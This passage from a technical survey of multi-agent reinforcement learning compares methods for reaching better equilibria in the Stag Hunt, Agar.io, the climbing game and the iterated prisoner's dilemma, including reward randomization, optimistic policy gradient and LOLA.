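The evaluation step matters because agents learn useless behaviour in many altered games. Tang and colleagues also repeated the Stag Hunt for ten rounds, with −50 for a lone stag hunter and the other payoffs as before. Plain PPO earned 20 points, the pair's total for hunting hare in every round. A pair trained on a game that rewarded only joint stag hunting earned 74.8 of a possible 80 points in the original game. Another pair, trained on a game that rewarded only mismatched choices, scored −470 in the original game.

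### The guarantee for the Stag Hunt

When only joint stag is rewarded, Stag is never worse than Hare, so practically every starting point leads to Stag/Stag, whereas hardly any do in the original game. The trained policies keep playing Stag when the original rewards are restored because Stag/Stag is also an equilibrium of that game, and they start inside the small region from which learning leads to it. That region requires each hunter to choose Stag at least about 98% of the time, and a score of 74.8 corresponds to a mismatch in only about one round in a hundred.

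Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for random rewards. If each of the four payoffs comes from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, and the starting policies are random too, then N altered games produce the Stag/Stag policy at least once with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N. The reason is that only two comparisons matter: whether Stag beats Hare against a stag hunter, and whether it does against a hare hunter. Each is equally likely to go either way, which gives four equally likely kinds of game:

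- If Stag wins both comparisons, every start leads to Stag/Stag.
- If Stag wins only against a stag hunter, the altered game is itself a coordination game. Its threshold is as likely to be high as low, so on average half the starts lead to Stag/Stag.
- If Hare wins both comparisons, the pair ends at Hare/Hare.
- If Stag wins only against a hare hunter, the agents end up doing opposite things.

A single altered game therefore succeeds with probability 1/4 + 1/8, or 37.5%. This is slightly below the 40% in the theorem, whose proof counts some games of the last kind as successes. With ten altered games, the probability that at least one succeeds is still above 99%.

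Random restarts in the original game need about 110 attempts to give the same assurance when a lone stag hunter gets −5, and about 24,000 when it gets −100. The number of altered games needed does not grow with the penalty, because the original payoffs are not used in training until the end. The theorem covers only the two-action matrix game, so the evidence for the larger games is experimental.

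### Results in Agar.io

In Agar.io, Tang and colleagues adjusted by hand how much an agent earns for eating the other learner and how much the two agents share their rewards. They tried four combinations in the standard setting and five in the aggressive one. The table gives one agent's average reward in the original game over three random seeds.

| Training method | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
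| Plain PPO | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| PPO with exploration bonus | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Best of several PPO runs (population training) | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Fully shared rewards | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Best altered game, before fine-tuning | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Reward-randomized policy gradient | 4.3 | 8.9 |

The gap in the aggressive setting is far larger than the variation between seeds, which was about 0.3 for the new method. Without fine-tuning, the best altered game in that setting had no sharing and no reward for eating the partner, which removes the incentive that breaks up the pair.

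The standard setting provides much weaker evidence. Agents from population training also learned to hunt cooperatively there and did as well as those trained on the best altered game, so the whole advantage of 0.5 appeared during fine-tuning. That advantage is modest given three seeds and standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3.

Part of the 8.9 also comes from the aggressive rules, which reward an agent for mass it eats but don't penalize it for mass it loses. Two agents can therefore gain reward by taking turns letting the other eat them. The final policies combined this with joint hunting. The combination earns both agents more reward, though it is not quite the cooperation the game was built to test.

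Tang and colleagues also used the pool of trained policies to train one agent against both cooperative and competitive opponents, then switched its opponent halfway through a game. After a switch to a cooperative opponent, the agent earned a reward of 2.5, compared with 3.6 for a specialist in cooperation and 1.1 for a specialist in competition. After a switch to a competitive opponent, it earned 0.7, compared with −0.2 for the cooperation specialist and 0.8 for the competition specialist.

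### Sharing rewards between players

Sharing rewards is an older remedy and a special case of altering them. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, call an agent prosocial if it maximises

U₁ = (1 − α) · R₁ + α · R₂

where R₁ is its own reward, R₂ is its partner's, and α = 0.5 gives them equal weight. They prove that in a Stag Hunt the good basin grows as either player's α rises. Above some level of α in just one player, the pair always ends at Stag/Stag.

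The Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 3, −5 and 1 gives a sense of the size of the effect. With α = 0.5, a mismatch is worth −1 to a prosocial hunter in either role, and that hunter's threshold falls from 6/7 to 2/7. Under exact gradient ascent, the share of starting points that lead to Stag/Stag changes as follows:

| Lone stag hunter's payoff | Neither shares | One shares | Both share |
|---|---|---|---|
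| −5 | 4.1% | 36.7% | 83.7% |
| −100 | 0.02% | 13.8% | 52.9% |

If both hunters share their rewards fully, more than half of the starting points lead to the better equilibrium, however large the penalty. The penalty for a mismatch is then the same for both actions, so the two equilibria differ only in their payoffs.

This result weakens in larger games. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested a grid game, which Tang and colleagues later adapted into Monster-Hunt, where a stag chases the nearest agent. Making one agent prosocial helped little. An exploring agent usually meets the stag while being chased, away from its partner, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it. Making both prosocial worked better, because each then also tries to keep its partner from being hurt. In a version where the stag runs away, the agents never learned to hunt. Sharing rewards made a joint catch more valuable, but the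 agents still almost never reached the stag at the same time by chance.

Coordination is also harder in larger groups. In a five-player game where everyone's success depends on the player who works least, the players coordinated poorly even when all were prosocial. In a star-shaped network, however, making only the central player prosocial could greatly raise the group's chance of reaching the good equilibrium.

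Sharing rewards can also teach agents the wrong kind of cooperation. In aggressive Agar.io, agents with fully shared rewards learned a strategy in which the smaller one waits in a corner to be eaten, and they almost never hunted together. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that a prosocial agent can be exploited in a social dilemma, and that other agents' rewards add noise to its learning signal.

Sharing also requires agents to see each other's rewards, which they rarely can outside a simulator. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, had agents estimate those rewards instead. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do. With independent PPO, the best versions of this method beat plain PPO in all three games tested. In Clean Up and a lever-pulling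 game called Escape Room, they matched agents that saw the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, true rewards gave a higher total, though nearly all of the extra went to one agent. Selfish incentives conflict with the common good in these games, so it is still unclear whether estimated rewards would also help in a Stag Hunt.

### What the method costs, and what later work changed

Reward randomization requires a game whose rewards break down into known events, and a simulator in which to change them. The designer also has to choose which reward weights to vary, as in Agar.io, and each set of weights needs its own training run. Tang and colleagues tried to avoid these separate runs by training a single network on all the weights at once, but learning was unstable and the network behaved almost identically whatever weights it received.

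The designer must also define "best" for the evaluation step. That was easy in these three games, because both agents earned the same in every equilibrium found. If one equilibrium favours one player and another favours the other, the designer has to choose between them. The method also cannot hold agents at an outcome that is not an equilibrium. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, fine-tuning would undo any cooperation learned on altered rewards. Tang and colleagues report rewards and behaviour, but not how much an agent could gain by deviating, so their evidence that the final policies are approximate equilibria is that further PPO training settled on them.

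Zhou and colleagues removed the need to know the reward structure. Their method, reward-switching policy optimization, trains policies one after another and forces each to differ from the earlier ones. After every episode, it computes how likely the earlier policies would have been to take the same actions. If the episode is unlikely enough under all of them, the new policy learns from the game's real reward. Otherwise it learns from a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour. In Monster-Hunt, the method found apple-eating, several ways of waiting for the monster, and the joint chase. In Escalation, the second policy it trained cooperated fully.

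Both parts were necessary in Monster-Hunt. Without the bonus, the learner rarely produced an episode different enough to count. With a bonus only for unusual actions, it never learned to chase the monster, because it could earn the bonus by standing and waiting in many slightly different ways. It also needed a bonus for rewards that the earlier policies' experience did not predict.

The remaining limitations have been harder to remove. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) rewarded chosen events to create varied training partners for an agent that cooks with people. It reports the same limitations, namely the knowledge needed to pick the events and the computation needed to build the pool of partners. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) looks for exploits in the commercial ice-hockey game NHL26 by giving each new agent no reward for strategies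 that earlier agents found. Its running time grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies sought, and a person still has to judge which of them are exploits.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original rewards and changes the training partners. Each agent maximises its original reward while playing with a partner that learns to steer it towards a particular strategy. The trained agent's behaviour is therefore a sensible response to at least one possible partner. In a game that rewards two agents for collecting coins of the same colour, the method produced two agents that preferred different colours. When the two played together, they detected the mismatch and adapted. Lauffer and colleagues aimed for variety and robustness rather than the equilibrium with the highest reward.

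The safe equilibrium holds up better when a partner makes mistakes, an advantage that average training reward does not capture. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied the learners' risk aversion in a Stag Hunt on a 9 × 9 grid. The most risk-averse learners settled on hare, with a team return near 20, while the less risk-averse reached stag, with a return near 60. The test was mild because the threshold for these payoffs is one half. When the partner began making random mistakes, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply, while the hare hunters kept most of theirs.

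## The climbing game: shared rewards and costly miscoordination

In the Stag Hunt, some starting points lead to the worse equilibrium even when both hunters share their rewards fully, so selfishness cannot explain those failures. The climbing game isolates them because its two players always receive the same reward. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the game, and researchers still test new cooperative methods on it. Each number below is the reward each player receives.

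| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A/A is the best outcome for both players and a Nash equilibrium. B/B is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches actions alone gets −30, 0 or 6 instead of 7. C/C is not an equilibrium, because player 1 can raise the shared reward from 5 to 6 by switching to B.

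### How learners climb to 7

Suppose both players start by choosing each action a third of the time. Their average rewards are then:

| Action | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| B | −5.7 | −7.7 |
| C | 1.7 | 3.7 |

C is the safe choice for both players, so policy gradient moves both towards it. With natural-gradient updates and a step of 0.1, player 2 chooses C 95% of the time after four updates and A only 2.5% of the time. B now earns player 1 an average of 5.1, while C earns 4.7, because player 2 rarely chooses A, which would give player 1 −30 for choosing B. Player 1 therefore moves to B.

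Player 2 follows much later. With A out of use, B is better than C for player 2 only when player 1 chooses B more than five times in six. By then, player 2's probability of choosing B has fallen below one in 10,000, and it takes about a hundred more updates to recover. The pair settles at B/B and earns 7. Player 1 would then prefer A only if player 2 switched from B to A in more than about 73% of rounds, and player 2 would prefer A only if player 1 did so in more than about 77%.

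Learners that estimate these averages from samples may not get that far, since player 2 hardly ever tries B. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for several methods on 25 rounds of the game. MAPPO scored 175, or 7 per round, as did HAPPO, a variant in which the agents update one after another, and two methods designed to improve exploration. HATRPO, a close relative of HAPPO, scored 150, which is what a pair stuck at B/C would earn.

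### Relative overgeneralization

Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralization. Learners drop the best joint action because each player's part of it earns a low reward against the other player's average behaviour. The term comes from work in the early 2000s on cooperative evolutionary algorithms, where separately evolving populations had the same problem.

Players learn to avoid the best joint action because their partners act randomly early in training. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two players earn 3 if both choose A and −6 if only one does. Any combination of the other two actions earns 0. A is the better choice only if the partner picks it more than two times in five. If both players start by choosing evenly among the three actions, each picks A only one time in three,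 so both learn to avoid it. An entropy bonus makes this worse at the start because it keeps the partner close to random for longer.

A centralised critic does not solve the problem. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about MADDPG, a policy-gradient method whose critic takes every agent's action as input. The critic can learn that A/A is worth 11. But when MADDPG updates one agent, it takes the other agents' actions from stored past play, so the update still averages over actions they took while exploring.

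The same failure occurs when actions are continuous. Wei and colleagues used a game in which each of two agents picks a number and the reward surface has two hills. The wide hill peaks at a reward of 0 when both agents pick −5, and the narrow hill peaks at 10 when both pick 5. The reward is the height of whichever hill is higher. At (0, 0), halfway between the peaks, the wide hill is at −4.4 and the narrow one at −40, so the gradient leads to the worse peak. MADDPG never found the better peak in 50 runs.

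### Convergence in Markov potential games

Policy gradient has a convergence guarantee in games like these because every common-payoff game is a Markov potential game. Markov potential games extend potential games to many states, so that when one player alone changes policy, the change in Φ equals the change in that player's expected return from any starting state. In a common-payoff game, Φ is the shared return itself.

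Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, prove convergence in three steps:

1. As in the Stag Hunt, players who each follow their own gradient climb Φ together.
2. If the steps are small enough, Φ never falls from one update to the next. It has a maximum, so it must level off.
3. The policies at which it levels off are Nash equilibria.

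Other theorems bound how long learning takes to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows that independent policy gradient needs on the order of 1/ε² updates when every gradient is exact. This number does not depend explicitly on how many states the game has. If the players must estimate their gradients from play, using a simple linear model for the values, the bound is on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies it by 100,000.

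For natural policy gradient with exact gradients, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, improve the rate to 1/ε. In a one-state game with n players and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their bound is

average deviation gain over K updates ≤ (2Φ_max / K) · (1 + 2√n / (cδ))

The proof shows that each update raises Φ by at least a fixed fraction of the current deviation gain. Since Φ cannot exceed Φ_max, the sum of the deviation gains is bounded. Here c is the smallest probability that any player ever puts on its current best action, and δ is the smallest gap between a player's best and second-best actions. Both can be tiny. In the run described above, B was player 2's best action at a point when its probability of choosing B was below one in 10,000, so the factor 1/c alone exceeds 10,000. For games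 with several states, the 1/ε rate holds only after an initial period of unknown length.

None of these theorems distinguishes B/B from A/A, because the deviation gain is zero at both. Fox and colleagues note that different starting points can lead to different final values of Φ, which made their proof harder than the single-agent one. Jordan and Kamgarpour's guarantee doesn't distinguish the two equilibria either. It covers players who each see only part of the state and rely on a short window of recent observations, and the number of samples they need does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

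In the Stag Hunt, Φ had its higher peak at the worse equilibrium, but in the climbing game Φ is the players' shared reward, so its highest peak is the outcome they both want. They still miss it, because a learner that never lets Φ fall cannot pass through the lower rewards in between. If both players at B/B shifted probability to A at the same speed, their average reward would fall to −10.6 before rising to 11. Going back through C/C is easier, but their average reward would still fall to 3.4 on the way.

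Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework*, attribute the failure to reach the best outcome to the agents' separate policies. They prove that in some cooperative games, policy gradient with separate policies and small steps ends at a suboptimal outcome from a whole region of starting points. Their example is a three-action game that gives a reward of 10, 5 or 1 when the players choose the same action and −30 when they don't.

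Suppose both players choose the action worth 5, and then each moves 1% of its probability to the action worth 10. They now match on the better action once in 10,000 rounds and mismatch in about 2% of rounds, so their average reward falls from 5 to 4.3. A single planner choosing both actions could move 1% of its probability from one matching pair to the other, which would raise the average to 5.05. In theory, single-agent policy gradient with a softmax policy reaches the best policy, so the failure comes from the players choosing separately, not from gradient ascent itself.

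### Clipping the advantage

The oldest remedy is to make each agent optimistic about its partner. In 2000, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed a form of Q-learning in which an agent raises its estimate for an action after a good result and never lowers it after a bad one. In the climbing game, player 1's estimates for A, B and C then rise to 11, 7 and 5, and player 2's to 11, 7 and 6, so both choose A. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that the method finds the best joint policy in deterministic environments. With neural networks, however, optimistic Q-learning tends to overestimate values and performs poorly.

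Zhao and colleagues brought the idea to policy gradient with a change of about one line. They run MAPPO but replace every negative advantage with zero:

L = E[ min( ρ · A⁺, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A⁺ ) ], with A⁺ = max(A, 0)

Actions that turned out well become more likely, while those that turned out badly lose probability only when other actions gain it. A version with an adjustable parameter η uses max(ηA, A), where A is the advantage, so η = 0 gives full optimism and η = 1 gives ordinary MAPPO.

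The effect on the first update in the climbing game is easy to calculate. With both players choosing at random, the average reward is −3.4, so A/A has an advantage of 14.4 and A/B one of −26.6, which clipping turns into 0. Averaged over the partner's choices, the advantages are:

| Action | Player 1, plain | Player 1, clipped | Player 2, plain | Player 2, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.9 | 6.0 | −2.9 | 6.0 |
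| B | −2.2 | 6.6 | −4.2 | 4.6 |
| C | 5.1 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Clipping removes most of A's handicap, but A still does not rank first for either player. Following the exact natural-gradient version in small steps from this start, with a critic that is always accurate, still leads the pair to B/B. Zhao and colleagues' PPO runs did reach A/A, with the full score of 275, so something this calculation leaves out must help, perhaps the noise in sampled batches or a critic that lags behind the policies. Their theorem shows that the optimal policy is a fixed point of the clipped update, but not that learning reaches it.

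The method also solved the penalty game, another test from Claus and Boutilier. Two joint actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and the agents receive a penalty if each aims for a different one of the two best joint actions. With penalties from 25 to 100, MAPPO earned 2 per round and the clipped version earned 10.

Zhao and colleagues then tested it on simulated robots, where different agents control different joints, and on the cooking game Overcooked. It beat strong baselines on 13 of the 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. On one robot task, performance improved steadily as η fell from 0.8 to 0. Learning on the robots was slower at first because the method discards information from bad outcomes.

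These results on larger tasks are weaker evidence about relative overgeneralization than the matrix games. Nobody has mapped the equilibria of the robot tasks, and Zhao and colleagues offer the link to miscoordination as a conjecture. Earlier work found that clipping negative advantages also helps single-agent PPO by keeping exploration from shrinking too early, which may explain some of the gain.

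### Optimism as risk-seeking

Clipping is a rule of thumb. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar update from the theory of risk. An ordinary agent values a gamble at its average, while a risk-seeking one gives more weight to the good outcomes. Their version of the value of a state is

V(s) = (1/β) · ln E[ e^(βQ(s, a)) ]

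where Q(s, a) is the value of joint action a, the average runs over the policies' choices, and β sets the appetite for risk. As β approaches 0 this becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the best case. The same number is what the agents would earn if they could depart from their current policies towards better ones, minus a penalty for how far they depart. The resulting policy gradient weights each action by e^(βA), where A is the advantage. This weight is large for good outcomes and close to zero for very bad ones, so it acts as a smooth form of clipping.

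In the climbing game with β = 0.15 and both players choosing at random, the formula gives player 1's actions A, B and C values of 4.9, 3.8 and 2.1, and player 2's values of 4.9, 1.7 and 4.1. A has the highest value for both, so the pair would move to A/A in a single step under one of Zhang and colleagues' two update rules, in which each agent switches entirely to its highest-valued action. If β were below about 0.125, player 2 would still choose C.

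Optimism changes where learners go without removing any equilibria. Zhang and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy is a stationary point of the optimistic objective exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, so a pair already at the B/B equilibrium would stay there.

In a small grid game with a penalty of −10 next to the best position, ordinary learners concentrated on a safe equilibrium and optimistic learners on the best one. The methods performed much more similarly in a second test, where two agents tilt a table to keep a ball centred. Over ten seeds, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2, an older optimistic method 167.9 and plain decentralised Q-learning 167.1. The standard deviations ranged from 1.6 to 4.1, so this is weak evidence for better average performance, though the best optimistic setting varied least between seeds.

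### When low rewards come from chance

The main objection to optimism is that a low reward can come from chance rather than from the partner's action. Suppose that C/C pays 14 half the time and −4 the other half, instead of always paying 5. The average is still 5, and ordinary learners still reach B/B and earn 7. But an agent that remembers only the best result of each action now rates C at 14, above the 11 for A. Both players choose C and earn 5 on average, less than ordinary learners do. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave random rewards to later work.

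Some methods respond by weakening the optimism. Hysteretic Q-learning lowers its estimates after bad results, but more slowly than it raises them after good ones. Lenient learners at first ignore most bad results and gradually come to count them all, on the reasoning that partners make most of their mistakes early. Zhao and colleagues' η plays a similar role. These methods need tuning, and the right amount of optimism depends on how much of the noise in an agent's rewards comes from chance rather than from its partners, which the agent doesn't know.

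Zhang and colleagues' definition handles the problem better in principle because it is optimistic only about the agents' choices and takes an ordinary average over the environment's random moves. But their algorithm for separate learners, in which each agent sees only its own action and the shared reward, requires a deterministic environment. In Zhu and colleagues' MaxMax Q-learning, each agent learns from the most valuable of the next states it thinks possible. They also restrict themselves to deterministic environments. An agent that gets −4 cannot tell whether chance or its partner's action caused the low reward unless it knows what the partner did.

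### Searching over joint actions

Methods that record every agent's actions during training can make that distinction. Multiagent soft Q-learning, Wei and colleagues' remedy for the two-hill game, trains a critic on joint actions. Each agent also learns a policy over joint actions, but carries out only its own part when acting. The policy chooses joint actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), so at a high temperature α it spreads over the whole surface, including both hills, and as α falls it concentrates on the higher one.

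Wei and colleagues kept α at 1 for 100 training epochs, then lowered it to 0.001 over the next 15. The agents found the better peak in 72% of runs. However, the game has only one state and two agents, and the joint action each agent must model grows with every agent added.

Ye and colleagues' transformation-and-distillation framework turns the team into a single agent. The players choose in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier choices, and receive the reward after the last one. In the climbing game, player 2 can then learn to match each of player 1's actions, after which A, B and C earn player 1 rewards of 11, 7 and 5. Player 1's first updates still point away from A because player 2 has not yet learned its replies, so the method depends on player 1 continuing to try A long enough for player 2 to learn to match it.

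Ye and colleagues prove that policies rank in the same order in this sequential problem as in the original game. Any single-agent method that is guaranteed to find the best policy therefore finds the best joint policy. In a second stage, separate policies learn to imitate the joint one, so the players no longer need to see each other's choices. This step loses no performance when every player sees the full state. The proof does not cover games where each player sees only part of the state, as in most benchmarks.

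With PPO as the single-agent method, the framework solved ten matrix games at once, which none of the six comparison methods could do. Ye and colleagues also built a StarCraft map with a trap. Three ranged units face a similar squad plus two other enemies, a weak one that stands closer and one that explodes and damages everything nearby. All three must shoot the exploding unit to stop it. If two of them shoot the nearer enemy, the third gains nothing by switching. MAPPO stayed in the trap, while the new method escaped after about 4 million steps. The new method also beat MAPPO on four of the six StarCraft maps shown in detail. The separate policies did about as well as the joint policy they imitated, though each result comes from only three seeds.

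Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, change the partner that each agent assumes. Their method is for no-conflict games, in which all players agree on which joint policy is best. Common-payoff games qualify, and so does the Stag Hunt. The policy gradient for agent i becomes

E[ ∇ log π(aᵢ | s) · ( Q(s, aᵢ, a⁺) − V(s) ) ]

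where a⁺ is the combination of the other agents' actions that makes Q highest, given agent i's own action aᵢ. In the climbing game, player 1 therefore values its actions at 11, 7 and 5 and player 2 at 11, 7 and 6, however badly the partner is playing at the time.

These are the same values that optimistic Q-learning reaches, but random rewards do not distort them. The critic learns the average reward of each joint action, and the method takes the maximum only over the partner's choices. If the reward for C/C were 14 or −4 with equal probability, the critic would still estimate its value as 5, and both players would still choose A.

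Christianos and colleagues report that the method reached the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-by-two no-conflict games and in three larger matrix games. It was also the only one of the eight methods they tested to solve all three harder tasks with many steps. Its main drawback is that the critic must compare joint actions, and ten agents with five actions each have nearly 10 million of them. A version that approximates the joint value with a graph of the agents' interactions avoids this problem and earned the second-highest returns.

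The assumption about the partner also doesn't break ties between equally good joint actions. In the penalty game, both good joint actions are worth 10, so each player values its own part in either one equally. Apart from small errors in the critics' estimates, nothing in the update makes the players pick the same one. Garrido-Merchán describes the general problem that treating a common-payoff game as one agent's choice among joint actions preserves the best achievable value, but not the information about which of several best joint actions each player will choose.

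The assumption fails differently outside no-conflict games. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 5 to a lone defector, a player who assumes its partner will act in the player's best interest expects 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. It therefore defects, and so does a partner who makes the same assumption.

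## The iterated prisoner's dilemma: learning that anticipates the other player's learning

In the Stag Hunt and the climbing game, the best outcome is an equilibrium that learners often miss. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the best joint outcome is not an equilibrium at all, and it becomes one only when the game repeats. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs, with player 1's first:

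| | Player 2: Cooperate | Player 2: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1: Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. It earns 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of −3 against a defector, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

### Why repetition helps, and why a known last round undoes it

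In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly, so each can base its next move on earlier ones. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Suppose each round counts γ times as much as the one before it, which is equivalent to a game that continues to another round with probability γ. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 1 immediately but loses 2 (2γ after discounting) in the next round, when its partner defects. Defecting is therefore worthwhile only if γ is below one half, and longer runs of defection give the same threshold. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, which corresponds to an average of 25 rounds. At that value, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium and earn −1 each per round. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, earning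 −2 each, and the repeated game has infinitely many other equilibria.

The cooperative equilibria depend on the players not knowing when the game will end. If both know that round 100 is the last, nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both defect there. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, nobody can punish a defection in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so in every equilibrium of a game of known length both players defect throughout.

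### Why independent learners defect

An untrained partner cooperates about half the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Against such a partner, cooperating earns an average of −2 per round and defecting earns −1. Policy gradient therefore lowers a player's probability of cooperating after every history, including a round of mutual cooperation.

The partner would have to reciprocate quite strongly to reverse this. Let a be the probability that it cooperates after the player has cooperated, and b the probability that it cooperates after the player has defected. Cooperating now costs the player 1 and raises its partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by a − b. The partner's cooperation is worth 2, so cooperating pays only if

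2γ(a − b) > 1

With γ = 0.96, the gap between a and b must exceed 0.52. An untrained partner's gap is close to zero, and training does not widen it, because against a player who cooperates half the time, the partner's own gradient lowers a and b equally fast. Both players would benefit from reciprocity if both already had it, but neither gains by being the first to learn to reciprocate a little.

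Foerster and colleagues found that, across 50 runs of the repeated game, pairs of independent learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 per round, which is almost complete mutual defection. These learners followed the exact gradient, so sampling noise was not the cause.

### The LOLA update

Learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, changes what each player maximises. Write θ¹ and θ² for the two players' policy parameters, V¹ and V² for their expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for gradients with respect to θ¹ and θ². An independent learner increases V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA learner increases its return after its partner's next update, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). The derivation has three steps:

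1. If the partner's update is small, a first-order expansion gives V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹.
2. LOLA assumes that the partner is an independent learner, so Δθ² = η ∇₂V², where η is the partner's step size, also called the look-ahead rate.
3. Differentiating with respect to θ¹, with the player's own step size δ, gives

change in θ¹ = δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the extra term, ∇₂V¹ measures how much player 1 gains from each possible change in player 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how player 1's policy alters the direction in which player 2 learns. Their product moves player 1 towards policies that make player 2's selfish learning go the way player 1 wants. (The full derivative has one more term, because ∇₂V¹ also depends on θ¹. Foerster and colleagues left it out to concentrate on the shaping effect.)

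In a single round, the extra term is zero. Player 2 loses 1 by cooperating whatever player 1 does, so player 1 has no influence on what player 2 learns.

In the repeated game it has some. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability y in every round, while player 1 cooperates with probability a after player 2 has cooperated and b after it has defected. Player 2's slope in y is 2γ(a − b) − 1, so raising a or lowering b makes cooperation more attractive to player 2. If all three probabilities start at one half, player 1's gradients are:

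| Player 1's probability of cooperating | Ordinary gradient | Extra term | Sum with η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| after player 2 cooperated (a) | −0.48 | +3.84η | +0.48 |
| after player 2 defected (b) | −0.48 | −3.84η | −1.44 |

An independent learner lowers both a, its probability of cooperating after player 2 cooperated, and b, its probability of cooperating after player 2 defected. The LOLA learner raises a and lowers b, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. Once a − b exceeds 0.52, player 2's own gradient starts to favour cooperation.

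If η is below 0.125, the extra term is too weak and a falls as well, at least at first. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) reports the same dependence in full training runs, where every method tested ended in mutual defection at a low look-ahead rate.

### LOLA's first results

Foerster and colleagues paired different learners in the repeated game and measured the average reward per round. Second-order LOLA assumes its partner is a LOLA learner instead of an independent one.

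| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Independent | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A player gains by switching from independent learning to LOLA, whether its partner uses independent learning or LOLA. Switching again to second-order LOLA gained nothing against a LOLA learner. Foerster and colleagues took this as early evidence against an arms race, but they had tested only gradient-based rules.

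They also counted 81% of LOLA play as tit-for-tat, compared with 21% for independent learners. The 21% is hard to reconcile with a reward of −1.98, so the measure probably includes partial matches, and the rewards are better evidence. LOLA's reward was somewhat lower, at −1.17, when gradients were estimated from sampled play. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the appearance of tit-for-tat surprised the researchers.

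The Coin Game extends the same dilemma over many moves. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents take every coin they can, they average zero points, and independent learners did this. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to their partner's parameters, compared with about 60% when they had to infer the partner's policy from its actions.

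### Four faults and their repairs

LOLA can push players away from an outcome that is already good. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show this with a game in which two riders face opposite ways on a tandem. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but both lose if their efforts don't balance. Independent learners stop at a balanced point with an average loss of 0. LOLA learners both push harder, each expecting the other to give way, and settle at an average loss of 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this "arrogant" behaviour. Their alternative, stable opponent shaping (SOS), shrinks the shaping term wherever it would keep the players from settling. SOS reached a loss of 0 on the tandem and played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Its convergence guarantee is local and, like the one for ordinary policy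 gradient, does not favour good equilibria over poor ones.

LOLA's assumption about its partner is false whenever two LOLA learners meet, but this is not the source of the arrogance. Willi and colleagues removed the inconsistency by training a pair of neural networks to produce updates that correctly anticipate each other. Their method, COLA, tolerated a wider range of look-ahead rates, and at a high rate it earned close to the best total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma with a noisy form of tit-for-tat. But they also proved that consistent updates can still push players off good resting points.

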